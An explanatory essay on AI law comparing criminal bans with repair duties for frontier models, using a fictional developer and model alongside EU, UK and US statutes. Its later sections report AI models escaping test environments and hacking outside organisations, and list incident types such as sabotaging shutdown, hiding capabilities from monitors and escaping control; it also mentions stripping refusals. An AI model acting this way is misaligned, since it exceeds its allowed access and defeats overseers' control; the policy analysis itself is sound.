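# Criminal bans and repair duties for AI systems with dangerous capabilities that are hard to measure

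## What is the difference between banning an AI system and requiring its repair?

A law can ban a dangerous AI system or require its repair. A ban forbids the system, or some act involving it, whatever precautions anyone takes. A repair duty (also called a remediation duty) requires someone to find the danger and reduce or remove it, after which the system may lawfully stay. Legislators already use both against narrow kinds of AI, such as tools for making child sexual abuse images. Frontier models are a harder case. These are the most capable general AI models of their time, and laws often identify them by the computing power used to train them. A frontier model can do many useful things, but it may also have a dangerous capability, which is something it can do, or be made to do, that could cause severe harm, whether or not it ever has.

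### An invented case

Suppose a developer called Larkfield trains a general-purpose model called Heron (both are fictional). Before release, Larkfield tests whether Heron can help a novice make a biological weapon. It recruits volunteers with no training in biology and gives half of them Heron and a web browser, and the other half only the browser. Everyone does harmless stand-in tasks, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol. Experts mark the answers without knowing who had the model, and Larkfield uses the gap between the two groups' scores to estimate how much Heron helps. For the test, Larkfield's engineers switch off Heron's refusals and spend some weeks trying to get its best performance. Testers call this elicitation, and they do it because a determined user might do the same.

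The law in this story sets its threshold at "substantial help to a novice", which a regulation defines as a specific score. Heron's estimated score is just below the threshold, but the margin of error extends above it. A second team with more time might well have scored Heron above the threshold.

One option is to make it a crime, punishable by prison, to make or possess any model above the line. If Heron really is above the line, Larkfield committed the offence by training it, before anyone had run a test, because the test only provides evidence of what Heron can do. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens does not help, because making or possessing the model is itself the offence. Leaving Heron unused on a server does not help either, since that is still possession. A possession offence can also cover things acquired before it took effect. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises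 Possession of Certain Porn Images Today*, the Ministry of Justice treats possession as a continuing act under Britain's new offences on certain violent pornography, so people had to delete images they had saved before the law took effect, including copies in cloud storage. A similar ban on models would require Larkfield to delete a model it had trained legally the year before.

If possessing an AI model were a crime, even testers would need a legal exception to hold it and measure what it can do. The UK faced this problem with its offence on AI generators of child abuse images. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a separate power for ministers to let chosen organisations possess such generators for purposes such as finding out what they can do.

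Under a repair duty with the same threshold, the same result would require Larkfield to reduce the danger, prove to a regulator that it has done so, and report what it found. It might remove the relevant papers from the training data and retrain Heron, teach Heron to refuse dangerous requests, screen conversations, or check who its customers are. It must then test Heron again. If the second result satisfies the regulator, Larkfield may keep and sell Heron. Larkfield violates the duty only if it skips these steps or lies about them.

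A ban is stricter than a repair duty for a model far over the danger threshold, but near the threshold the repair duty can be stricter. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove that Heron is over the threshold, so an imprecise measurement helps Larkfield. If a repair duty requires the developer to show that the danger has fallen, the same imprecision hurts Larkfield, which has to keep working until the whole margin of error is below the threshold. The weakness of a repair duty is the retest after the repair. A developer that wants to release its model has a reason to stop testing once it gets a good result, and a regulator who sees only that result cannot tell whether the repair worked or the measurement was lucky.

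### What the rule demands, and what enforces it

A ban requires people to abstain from something, while a repair duty requires them to fix something. Either rule can be enforced through criminal law or by other means. A court may send violators to prison after a criminal conviction, or order them to pay the state a civil penalty, which involves no conviction. A regulator may impose an administrative fine, subject to appeal. A court or an official may order a named party to do something or stop doing it. A person who has suffered harm may sue for damages.

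Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans the sale, deployment or use of AI systems for certain practices in the Union. The guide *Chapter II*, from an independent information site on the Act, counts ten prohibitions and notes that no assessment, documentation or consent makes a prohibited practice lawful. The top fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, and the Act itself does not impose prison sentences. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, adds that applying them takes a case-by-case assessment. There can therefore still be plenty of argument about whether a ban covers a given system.

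Criminal law can also back a duty to repair. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, introduces a duty to take down intimate images within 48 hours, with personal criminal liability for those who fail to comply, as the law firm Osborne Clarke reports in *Online Safety*. The platform may stay in business but must remove the images. For unlawful weapons content, the same act combines a removal regime with civil penalties, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Regime Extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*. The act also contains a plain criminal ban on AI generators of child abuse images. An older British example comes from workplace safety. An inspector can serve an employer with an improvement notice, which orders the employer to fix a workplace by a set date, and an employer who ignores the notice commits a crime.

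| What stands behind the rule | Ban: abstain | Repair duty: fix |
|---|---|---|
| Prison | UK offence of making or possessing an AI generator of child abuse images: up to 5 years | UK duty to take down intimate images within 48 hours, with personal criminal liability |
| Civil penalty or administrative fine | Article 5 of the EU AI Act: up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | UK removal regime for unlawful weapons content |
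| Order | Court injunction against selling a product that infringes a patent | UK improvement notice to an employer; defying it is a crime |
| Damages | A firm that copies a patented product, however carefully, pays the patent's owner | A shop that leaves a known hazard on its floor pays the customer who falls |

One law can also impose a ban on one party and a repair duty on another. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish non-consensual sexual images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of notice, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

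### The parts of a crime

When breaking a rule is a crime, prosecutors have to prove several distinct elements. *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (2024), a guide the Congressional Research Service wrote for US legislators, describes them. There is an act, and there may be a circumstance, which is a fact that has to hold during the act. If a town made it a crime to jaywalk at 2 p.m., jaywalking would be the act and the hour would be the circumstance. Some crimes also require a result, such as a death in homicide, and most require a guilty state of mind, or mens rea.

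In the ban on Heron, the act is training or keeping the model, and the circumstance is that the model can give a novice substantial help. The offence requires no result, so it can be committed even if nobody has made a weapon or tried to. Training a large model is easy to prove because it leaves contracts, electricity bills and a very large file, but nearly all the difficulty of a ban on capabilities comes from the circumstance.

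The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, counts possession as an act if the possessor knowingly obtained the thing, or knew he controlled it for long enough to have got rid of it. Under that wording, Larkfield would have a short time to delete Heron after learning what it was before possessing it counted as an act. Training Heron would still be an offence if the statute covers making. A failure to act can also be a crime, but only if the definition of the offence includes it or another law imposes a duty to act. Repair duties with criminal penalties punish this kind of failure.

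Punishing people for failing to act raises a problem of fair warning. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court reversed a conviction under a Los Angeles ordinance that required people with a criminal record to register, because the defendant's conduct was wholly passive and nothing would have alerted her to the duty. The Congressional Research Service notes that many registration laws have since survived challenges, and in one case the court relied on the defendant's knowledge that he had to register. A frontier AI developer with a legal department would have trouble relying on *Lambert*.

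The state of mind needs more care than the act, partly because it can differ from one element to the next. Foster (2021), in *Mens Rea*, lists the questions that keep coming up with federal crimes: whether the statute requires a mental state at all, which elements the requirement covers, and what its words mean. Larkfield certainly meant to train Heron. Whether it meant, knew or suspected that Heron would be dangerous is a separate matter, and much of the fight in a real case would be about which of these the statute demands. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) ranks the possibilities, using the Model Penal Code's terms. Applied to Heron's capability, from the most blameworthy down, they look like this:

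- Purpose, or intent: Larkfield wants a model that can help make weapons, and trains Heron for that.
- Knowledge: Larkfield has no such wish but is practically certain that Heron will be able to help.
- Recklessness: Larkfield is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that Heron will be able to help, and trains it anyway.
- Negligence: the risk never occurs to Larkfield, though a reasonable developer would have seen it.
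- Strict liability: Larkfield's state of mind makes no difference; if Heron has the capability, that is enough.

The Congressional Research Service describes strict liability as a limited category that mostly covers hazardous things, such as explosives and toxic substances, whose nature puts people on notice that the law probably regulates them. Whether a language model belongs in this category is open to dispute.

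A statute can set different levels of fault for different acts. Under the British offence on image generators, in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a person accused of possessing or supplying one has a defence if he proves that he did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect it. This is close to a negligence standard, with the burden of proof on the accused. A person accused of making one has no such defence. The section is not yet in force. It takes effect only when the Secretary of State appoints a day, and the official online text still marks it "prospective".

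### How sure a court must be, and who answers

In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove every element beyond reasonable doubt. Courts mostly decline to put a number on that, though English judges tell jurors that they must be sure. In most civil cases, the party bringing the claim has to show only that it is more likely true than not (the "balance of probabilities" in England, "preponderance of the evidence" in America). The choice of enforcer can therefore decide the case when a model is near the line. Suppose that a court, after hearing experts on both sides, thinks Heron is probably over the line but would not be surprised to learn otherwise. Larkfield would lose a suit for a civil penalty but be acquitted in a prosecution, even if the rule were worded exactly the same in both.

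Larkfield is a company, so it cannot go to prison and has no state of mind of its own. The law therefore attributes to it the conduct and state of mind of people inside it. In US federal courts, a company answers for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, a rule that goes back to a 1909 Supreme Court railroad case. In the UK, since 29 June 2026, an organisation commits any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority, under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, the whole organisation or a substantial part of it. Larkfield's head of research would very likely qualify.

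Liability can also pass from the company to its officers. Under the image-generator offence in section 72, a director or manager who consented to or connived at the company's crime is also liable. A large developer may treat a fine as a business expense, but whoever approves the training run has to consider the risk of a personal conviction. Liability can pass in either direction whether the rule is a ban or a repair duty.

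### Capability, use, harm and safeguard

A legislature worried about Heron could target four different things. The capability is what Heron can do or what someone can make it do. A use is an instance of someone employing that capability, such as a user asking for help with a pathogen. The harm is the outbreak that might follow. A safeguard is anything meant to keep the capability from causing harm, such as a refusal, a filter, or a check on who may have an account. One can easily be present without another. Heron may have the capability for years without anyone using it harmfully, and the safeguard might stop most harmful attempts.

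Existing bans tend to aim at use and harm. The preamble to the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the banned manipulative systems as those with the objective or effect of distorting a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The British image-generator offence covers a thing made or adapted "for use for creating" the images, so it depends on the thing's purpose and does not obviously cover an ordinary image model that a stranger could misuse. By contrast, the American bill that Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban any AI system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities matching or exceeding human ones across a broad range of tasks, regardless of how anyone uses it.

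The words "can easily be modified" affect what counts as repair. If Larkfield trains Heron to refuse, it adds a safeguard but may leave the underlying knowledge intact, and someone who obtains the model's files could perhaps train the refusals away in an afternoon. If Larkfield removes the knowledge itself, it lowers the capability. Both changes count as repair under a rule that measures Heron with its safeguards on, but only removing the knowledge counts if the rule measures it with the safeguards off, as Larkfield did in its own test. A statute that doesn't specify which measurement applies leaves its threshold unclear.

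A developer can obey a ban only if it can find out in advance what is forbidden, and a court can convict only if it can tell whether the accused broke the ban. American courts may strike down a criminal law so vague that ordinary people cannot understand what it forbids, and they read a merely ambiguous statute in the defendant's favour, a principle known as the rule of lenity (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A capability test does not provide a clear boundary, because its result is an estimate that depends on who did the testing and how long they had, and better elicitation may later change it. When Larkfield starts training, it does not know whether it is about to commit a crime, and after the test it is still not certain whether it has. A repair duty can treat the same estimate as a reason to do more work, but somebody then has to use another estimate to decide when the work is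 finished.

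## Which AI systems are already banned, and how are the bans written?

Several legislatures have banned AI systems based on facts that don't require measuring what the systems can do, such as what the developer was trying to build or what kind of picture the system produces. The European Union and Texas punish violations with financial penalties, and the UK punishes them with prison. Tennessee's legislature considered long prison terms for people who train companion chatbots, but ordered a study instead.

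### The European Union's prohibited practices

Article 5 of the EU AI Act began with eight prohibitions. In brief, they cover:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm
- scoring people on their social behaviour, then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did
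- predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile or personality alone
- building face-recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people live in public places for the police, except in narrow cases such as the search for a missing person

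Most of the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbid a use in a particular setting. For example, a call centre may not use software to read its employees' emotions from their voices, but Article 5 does not stop it from using the same software on its customers.

The ban on manipulation is harder to apply. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's copy of the text, shows how many things a regulator has to establish:

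1. Someone sells the system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
3. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. The decision causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

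The Bundesnetzagentur stresses that the conditions are cumulative, so a system that meets only four of them is not prohibited. The words "objective, or the effect" in the third condition determine how much the company's state of mind matters. Suppose a lender's chatbot learns from sales data that anxious customers sign more often if it invents a deadline. Nobody at the lender asked for this. The lender could argue over the word "purposefully", but showing that it never set out to distort anyone's choices is not enough of a defence, because the third condition also covers effects. Under the Act's preamble, the lender need not have intended significant harm either, provided that the harm results from the manipulation. The regulator still has to show that customers would have decided differently without the false deadline, which requires evidence about people's behaviour that tests of the chatbot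 alone cannot supply.

National regulators called market surveillance authorities enforce the bans, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* cover their role and the penalties. Article 99 caps fines at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. A firm with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore owe up to €700 million. When setting the amount, regulators consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently and what it did to reduce the harm. Intent or negligence can therefore raise the fine, but a company may be liable without either. The fines are administrative and don't result in a criminal record.

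In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), it adds two prohibitions to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, describes them as bans on selling, putting into service or using AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or that generate child sexual abuse material. Both carry the same top fine as the original eight prohibitions, since *Chapter II* places all ten in the highest penalty tier. Violations should be easier to prove than manipulation, because a regulator can look at the images instead of tracing an effect on somebody's decisions.

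The AI Act leaves member states free to add criminal offences, and Italy has done so. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 makes it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to harm someone by spreading AI-made or AI-altered images, video or audio of them without their consent, if the material could be mistaken for real. The offence covers spreading the material, so neither breaching Article 5 of the AI Act nor building the tool is enough to commit it.

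The Italian law also requires the government to make it a crime, by decree, to fail to adopt or update safety measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI. This would apply where the failure creates a concrete danger to life, public safety or national security, and negligence could be enough for a conviction. Such a repair duty with criminal penalties would concern the fictional Larkfield and its model Heron more directly than anything in Article 5, because a court would ask whether Larkfield had taken proper precautions against a concrete danger.

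### Tools for making abuse images in the UK

Section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains an offence on generators of child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence covers a "thing" that someone makes or adapts for use in creating such images or in helping to create them, and a thing can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form". It therefore covers a complete model, a website that runs one, and a small file that modifies an ordinary image model to produce abuse images.

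The Home Office had the retuned models in mind. Its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who train off-the-shelf models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such material online, identified one web page with links to models trained on the likenesses of 128 named victims. The factsheet also says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", but section 72 contains no exemption for them. Developers have to rely on its purpose test, and the section does not say how a court should infer purpose when a developer knowingly sells a general image model to customers who misuse it.

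Some of the defences narrow the ban. A person charged with possessing a generator has a defence if he received it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. An internet company that stores a generator uploaded by a user commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and promptly removed it or disabled access on finding out. The offence therefore works much like a repair duty for companies that host other people's files.

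Testing needs wider permission than an exception to this one offence, because a tester who gets a model to produce a child abuse image is making that image, which is already a crime. Section 111 therefore lets the Secretary of State write regulations that protect authorised testers against a long list of offences, including the making of indecent photographs of children. Testers may investigate whether someone made or adapted the technology to produce prohibited material, and whether it "may be used" to produce it. The second question is about capability, so it covers ordinary models that nobody designed for abuse. The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation and make it a crime to break them. The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but section 111 does not protect anyone until ministers make the regulations.

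The same act deals differently with "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate pictures of real people. Under section 99, in force since 29 June 2026, making, adapting or supplying such a tool is an offence punishable by up to three years in prison. Possession alone is not an offence. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the tool's purpose depends on whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the accused made or supplied it for this use. A jury could look at the advertising, the sample images and the buttons on the screen, whatever the seller claims to have intended.

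A person accused under section 99 has a defence if he proves that he took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make such images without consent. The section is therefore partly a repair duty, and neglecting it can lead to prison. Section 72 has no equivalent defence, probably because some people consent to fake intimate pictures of themselves, but nobody can lawfully order an abuse image of a child. Under section 99, a developer of a general image model can point to its filters and identity checks, but it would have to convince a court that these were all the steps it could reasonably have taken. That is hard to do when users keep finding ways around them.

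### Texas bans intentions

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149, or TRAIGA), passed in 2025, bases most of its bans on what the developer or deployer intended. It took effect on 1 January 2026. A person may not develop or deploy an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent to discriminate.

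Two of the bans are narrower and apply only if the developer's "sole intent" is to impair constitutional rights, or to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. A company that builds an image generator to make money from advertising to both artists and abusers could argue that abuse was not its only aim. Another provision forbids anyone from intentionally developing or distributing a chatbot that describes sexual conduct while imitating a child. The act also bans social scoring and some biometric identification, but only by government bodies. IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* quotes a comment that the effect on private companies will be limited because every prohibition that applies to them requires intent.

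The state attorney general enforces the act, and individuals cannot sue under it. After a complaint, the attorney general may demand a description of the system's purpose, its training data, the metrics used to evaluate it and its known limitations. If the attorney general finds a violation, the office must notify the company and wait 60 days before suing, which is known as a cure period. If the company fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its internal policies to prevent another violation, the state cannot sue.

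A company that does not cure the violation faces civil penalties:

| Type of violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Curable, or a breach of the company's written statement that it has cured the violation | $10,000 to $12,000 each |
| Uncurable | $80,000 to $200,000 each |
| Continuing | $2,000 to $40,000 a day |

A court decides whether a violation was curable, but the enforcement provisions do not explain how it should decide. A company can retrain a chatbot that encourages self-harm but cannot undo the conversations users have already had, so either side could argue its case on whether the violation was curable. The penalties are small compared with the European fines, at least until the daily penalty accumulates. At the maximum daily rate, a violation that continued for a year would cost $14.6 million. State agencies can also fine people they license up to $100,000, according to IAPP.

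The act also says that a company is not liable if it discovers the violation through its own testing, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails. Nor is a company liable for what another person does with its system, and the attorney general cannot collect a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. Larkfield could therefore train Heron, test it with its refusals switched off and leave it on a server without owing Texas a penalty, though it would be committing a crime the whole time under the invented possession offence.

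### Tennessee's felony became a study

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026; House companion HB 1455) was much harsher as introduced. It would have made it a Class A felony, punishable by 15 to 60 years in prison, to "knowingly train" AI to do any of eight things. Some were plainly harmful, such as encouraging suicide or homicide, or urging users to cut themselves off from their families. Others were providing emotional support, acting as a companion, and simulating a human being "in appearance, voice, or other mannerisms". The bill did not require that anyone be harmed.

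The bill's wording made the offence even broader. The crime was to train "artificial intelligence", which the bill defined far more broadly than "chatbot". Customer-service bots, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants were excluded only from the definition of "chatbot", so the exclusions apparently protected nobody. Training also included developing a large language model if the developer knew that someone would use it to teach the offending AI. A company that sold a general model to the makers of companion apps might therefore have counted as a trainer.

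National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) objected that every major chatbot is built to simulate human conversation. It argued that developers cannot train a model to talk naturally while leaving out companionship and advice, and that they rarely control what other firms do with a model after release. The article overstates the offence by treating the deployment of voice chatbots as criminal, when only training was covered, but its main objection is sound. "Knowingly train AI to provide emotional support" could mean training a system for that purpose, or training one while aware that it will comfort people. On the second reading, nearly every chatbot developer would be guilty, because they all know that users confide in their products.

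Under the bill's civil provisions, a person harmed by a violation could sue for actual damages or a fixed $150,000. A court could also order the developer to retrain the system or to shut it down until the problem was corrected. A developer could repair its system under such an order and still go to prison for having trained it.

None of this became law. According to FastDemocracy, both chambers amended and passed the bill on 23 April 2026, and the Senate accepted the House's final version by 26 votes to 4. The governor signed it on 22 May, but the final version only requires a state advisory commission, TACIR, to study AI and report by 31 January 2027. LegiList's *SB 1493* is misleading because it marks the bill as enacted but summarises the original felony.

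According to TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026), one of the eight forbidden behaviours survives in a separate act, which prohibits a chatbot from presenting itself as able to serve as a qualified mental health professional. A bill that would have required developers to assess risks to children, write safety plans and report incidents did not pass. Tennessee therefore dropped both the felony and its closest equivalent to a repair duty. TACIR also notes that frequent updates make models' capabilities and limits difficult to assess, and that developers don't always know how a chatbot will respond to a prompt. A prosecutor who had to prove that a developer knowingly trained a particular behaviour would have faced the same difficulty.

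### No enacted ban depends on general capability

These laws differ in what brings a system under the ban, and in whether precautions help the person who built it.

| Ban | What it turns on | Do precautions help? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, manipulation | Purpose or effect, plus actual or likely harm | Only if they prevent one of the conditions |
| EU, emotion inference at work | Use in a particular setting | No |
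| EU, intimate and child abuse images | What the system generates | Only if they stop it generating the images |
| UK, child abuse image generators | The purpose for which someone made or adapted the tool | Not for the maker |
| UK, nudification tools | Purpose, as a reasonable person would see it | Yes, if the accused took all reasonable steps |
| Texas | The developer's or deployer's intent | Yes, through testing or a cure within 60 days |
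| Tennessee, as introduced | The behaviour that someone knowingly trained | Not against the criminal charge |

None of these bans depends on a model reaching a measured level of general ability. Tennessee's clause on simulating a human being came closest to banning a broad capability, and it had no threshold. The British testing power concerns capability, but a positive result does not make the model illegal.

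When a tool is narrow, a ban can rely on its purpose instead of measuring its capability. Someone who trains an image model on thousands of abuse pictures leaves evidence of what it is for, and such a model has hardly any other use, so a prosecutor does not need to measure how good it is. Purpose helps a prosecutor much less with a general model. Larkfield built Heron to write code and answer questions, and its emails and advertisements would confirm that. If Heron can also help a novice make a pathogen, Larkfield never intended it, so a ban based on purpose does not cover it. The European ban on manipulation can cover unintended effects, but it concerns distorted decisions, and a user who asks Heron for help with a weapon has made up his own mind. Tennessee's original bill might well have made training Heron a felony, but more easily because of its friendly conversation than because of its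 knowledge of biology.

A separate chapter of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The American and British superintelligence bills would go further and ban systems based on what they can do.

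## How do duties to repair work for the most capable models?

A full repair regime for frontier models has six steps. A trigger brings the developer under the law. The developer assesses the danger, mitigates it and reports to an official. The official can order further measures, and a developer that disobeys pays a penalty. The EU AI Act has all six. California and New York make developers publish a safety plan and follow it, but mostly let them decide how much repair is enough. Two bills in the US Congress would let officials stop a model, though one has little to do with repair.

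### The European Union's rules on systemic risk

A general-purpose model comes under the AI Act's strictest duties if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these are hard to measure, Article 51 presumes them for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider (whoever develops the model and puts it on the market) must notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold. A wrong classification does much less damage than a wrongful conviction, since its first consequence is that the provider has to do safety work.

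Article 55 sets out that work. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

Article 55 does not set how much risk may remain. Providers that sign a code of practice must set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed. If the fictional Larkfield signed the code, it would have to explain why it considered Heron's borderline biology score acceptable, and the Commission could disagree.

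The Commission would normally start with questions. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information, and if these are insufficient it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Article 93 allows it to request mitigation if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, or to withdraw or recall the model. Heron's margin of error, which would help Larkfield in a criminal trial, could well support a serious concern.

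Before using Article 93, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Most cases will probably end this way if the Commission keeps its current approach, since it calls technical dialogue its "first tool of choice".

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million, less than half the maximum for a prohibited practice. The Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently breached its duties, withheld or falsified information, refused access to the model, or ignored a measure under Article 93. To fine Larkfield for ignoring a measure, the Commission would need to prove what it told Larkfield to do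 and that Larkfield intentionally or negligently failed to do it, but it would not have to prove Heron's exact capability again.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists among them the powers to access models and require risk mitigation. By early December the Commission had used only its power to ask for information.

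The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, who represents providers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Another went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release.

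By then the Commission had a real case to consider. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its model Claude had broken into three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* attributes those intrusions to a testing partner's configuration mistake, which gave Claude real internet access during what was meant to be a simulation.

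A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It also asked how they had changed their safety practices and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). KultureGeek dates the replies to 24 November.

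In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced an order to mitigate, a withdrawal or a fine.

The companies have a plausible defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether this exemption covers these incidents. According to *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* (Punto Informatico), a Commission official told journalists that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. That is hard to reconcile with *The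 EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), which describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release. Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it expressly covers risks from a model's development. If the official's narrower reading prevails, the duty to repair will begin only after an escaped model has affected the EU market, which is too late to prevent the accident.

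Timing also limits the Act's reach, because models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

The reporting step has a weakness that more powers would not fix. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had filed incident reports but do not always know what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Checking a repair also requires staff who can test models. Of the AI Office's 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

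### How "unreasonable risk" disappeared from state law

California came close to enacting a stricter duty in 2024. The bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to build in a way to shut the model down, write a safety protocol, test the model, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling such a harm.

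Under that clause, Larkfield could have used Heron once it had reduced the risk to a reasonable level. The clause combined a ban with a repair duty and left a court to decide what was reasonable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, while smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

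In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which at first prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and legislators agreed to rewrite it. Amendments in 2026 removed the prohibition and made the law similar to one that California had enacted in the meantime.

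That Californian law is SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

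SB 53 compels some repair, because a developer must follow its own framework or pay up to $1 million for a violation. If Larkfield's framework promised to retrain any model that scored above 60 on its biology test, and Heron scored 65, skipping the retraining would break the law. But Larkfield chose that threshold itself, and could have set it at 80 or promised only to "consider appropriate safeguards". It may also change the framework later, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Neither California nor New York gives an official the power to prescribe a particular repair or to keep a dangerous model off the market.

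These laws avoid the measurement problem by letting the developer choose the test and the threshold. A prosecutor or regulator then only has to compare what the company promised with what it did. But a company with a vague plan faces less legal risk than one with a precise plan.

### A kill switch without a repair

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power.

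The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its capabilities from a monitor, escaping control, or doing something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. This power is narrower than the one described in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), which says it covers models that the government considers too dangerous. If Heron could help a novice make a pathogen but no covered incident had occurred, the Secretary could not issue an order.

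Even the Hugging Face attack might fall outside the bill, because an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that its models were in a test, and the government could reply that the models left the test when they broke into another company's computers. The bill does not settle the point, perhaps because its published text is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

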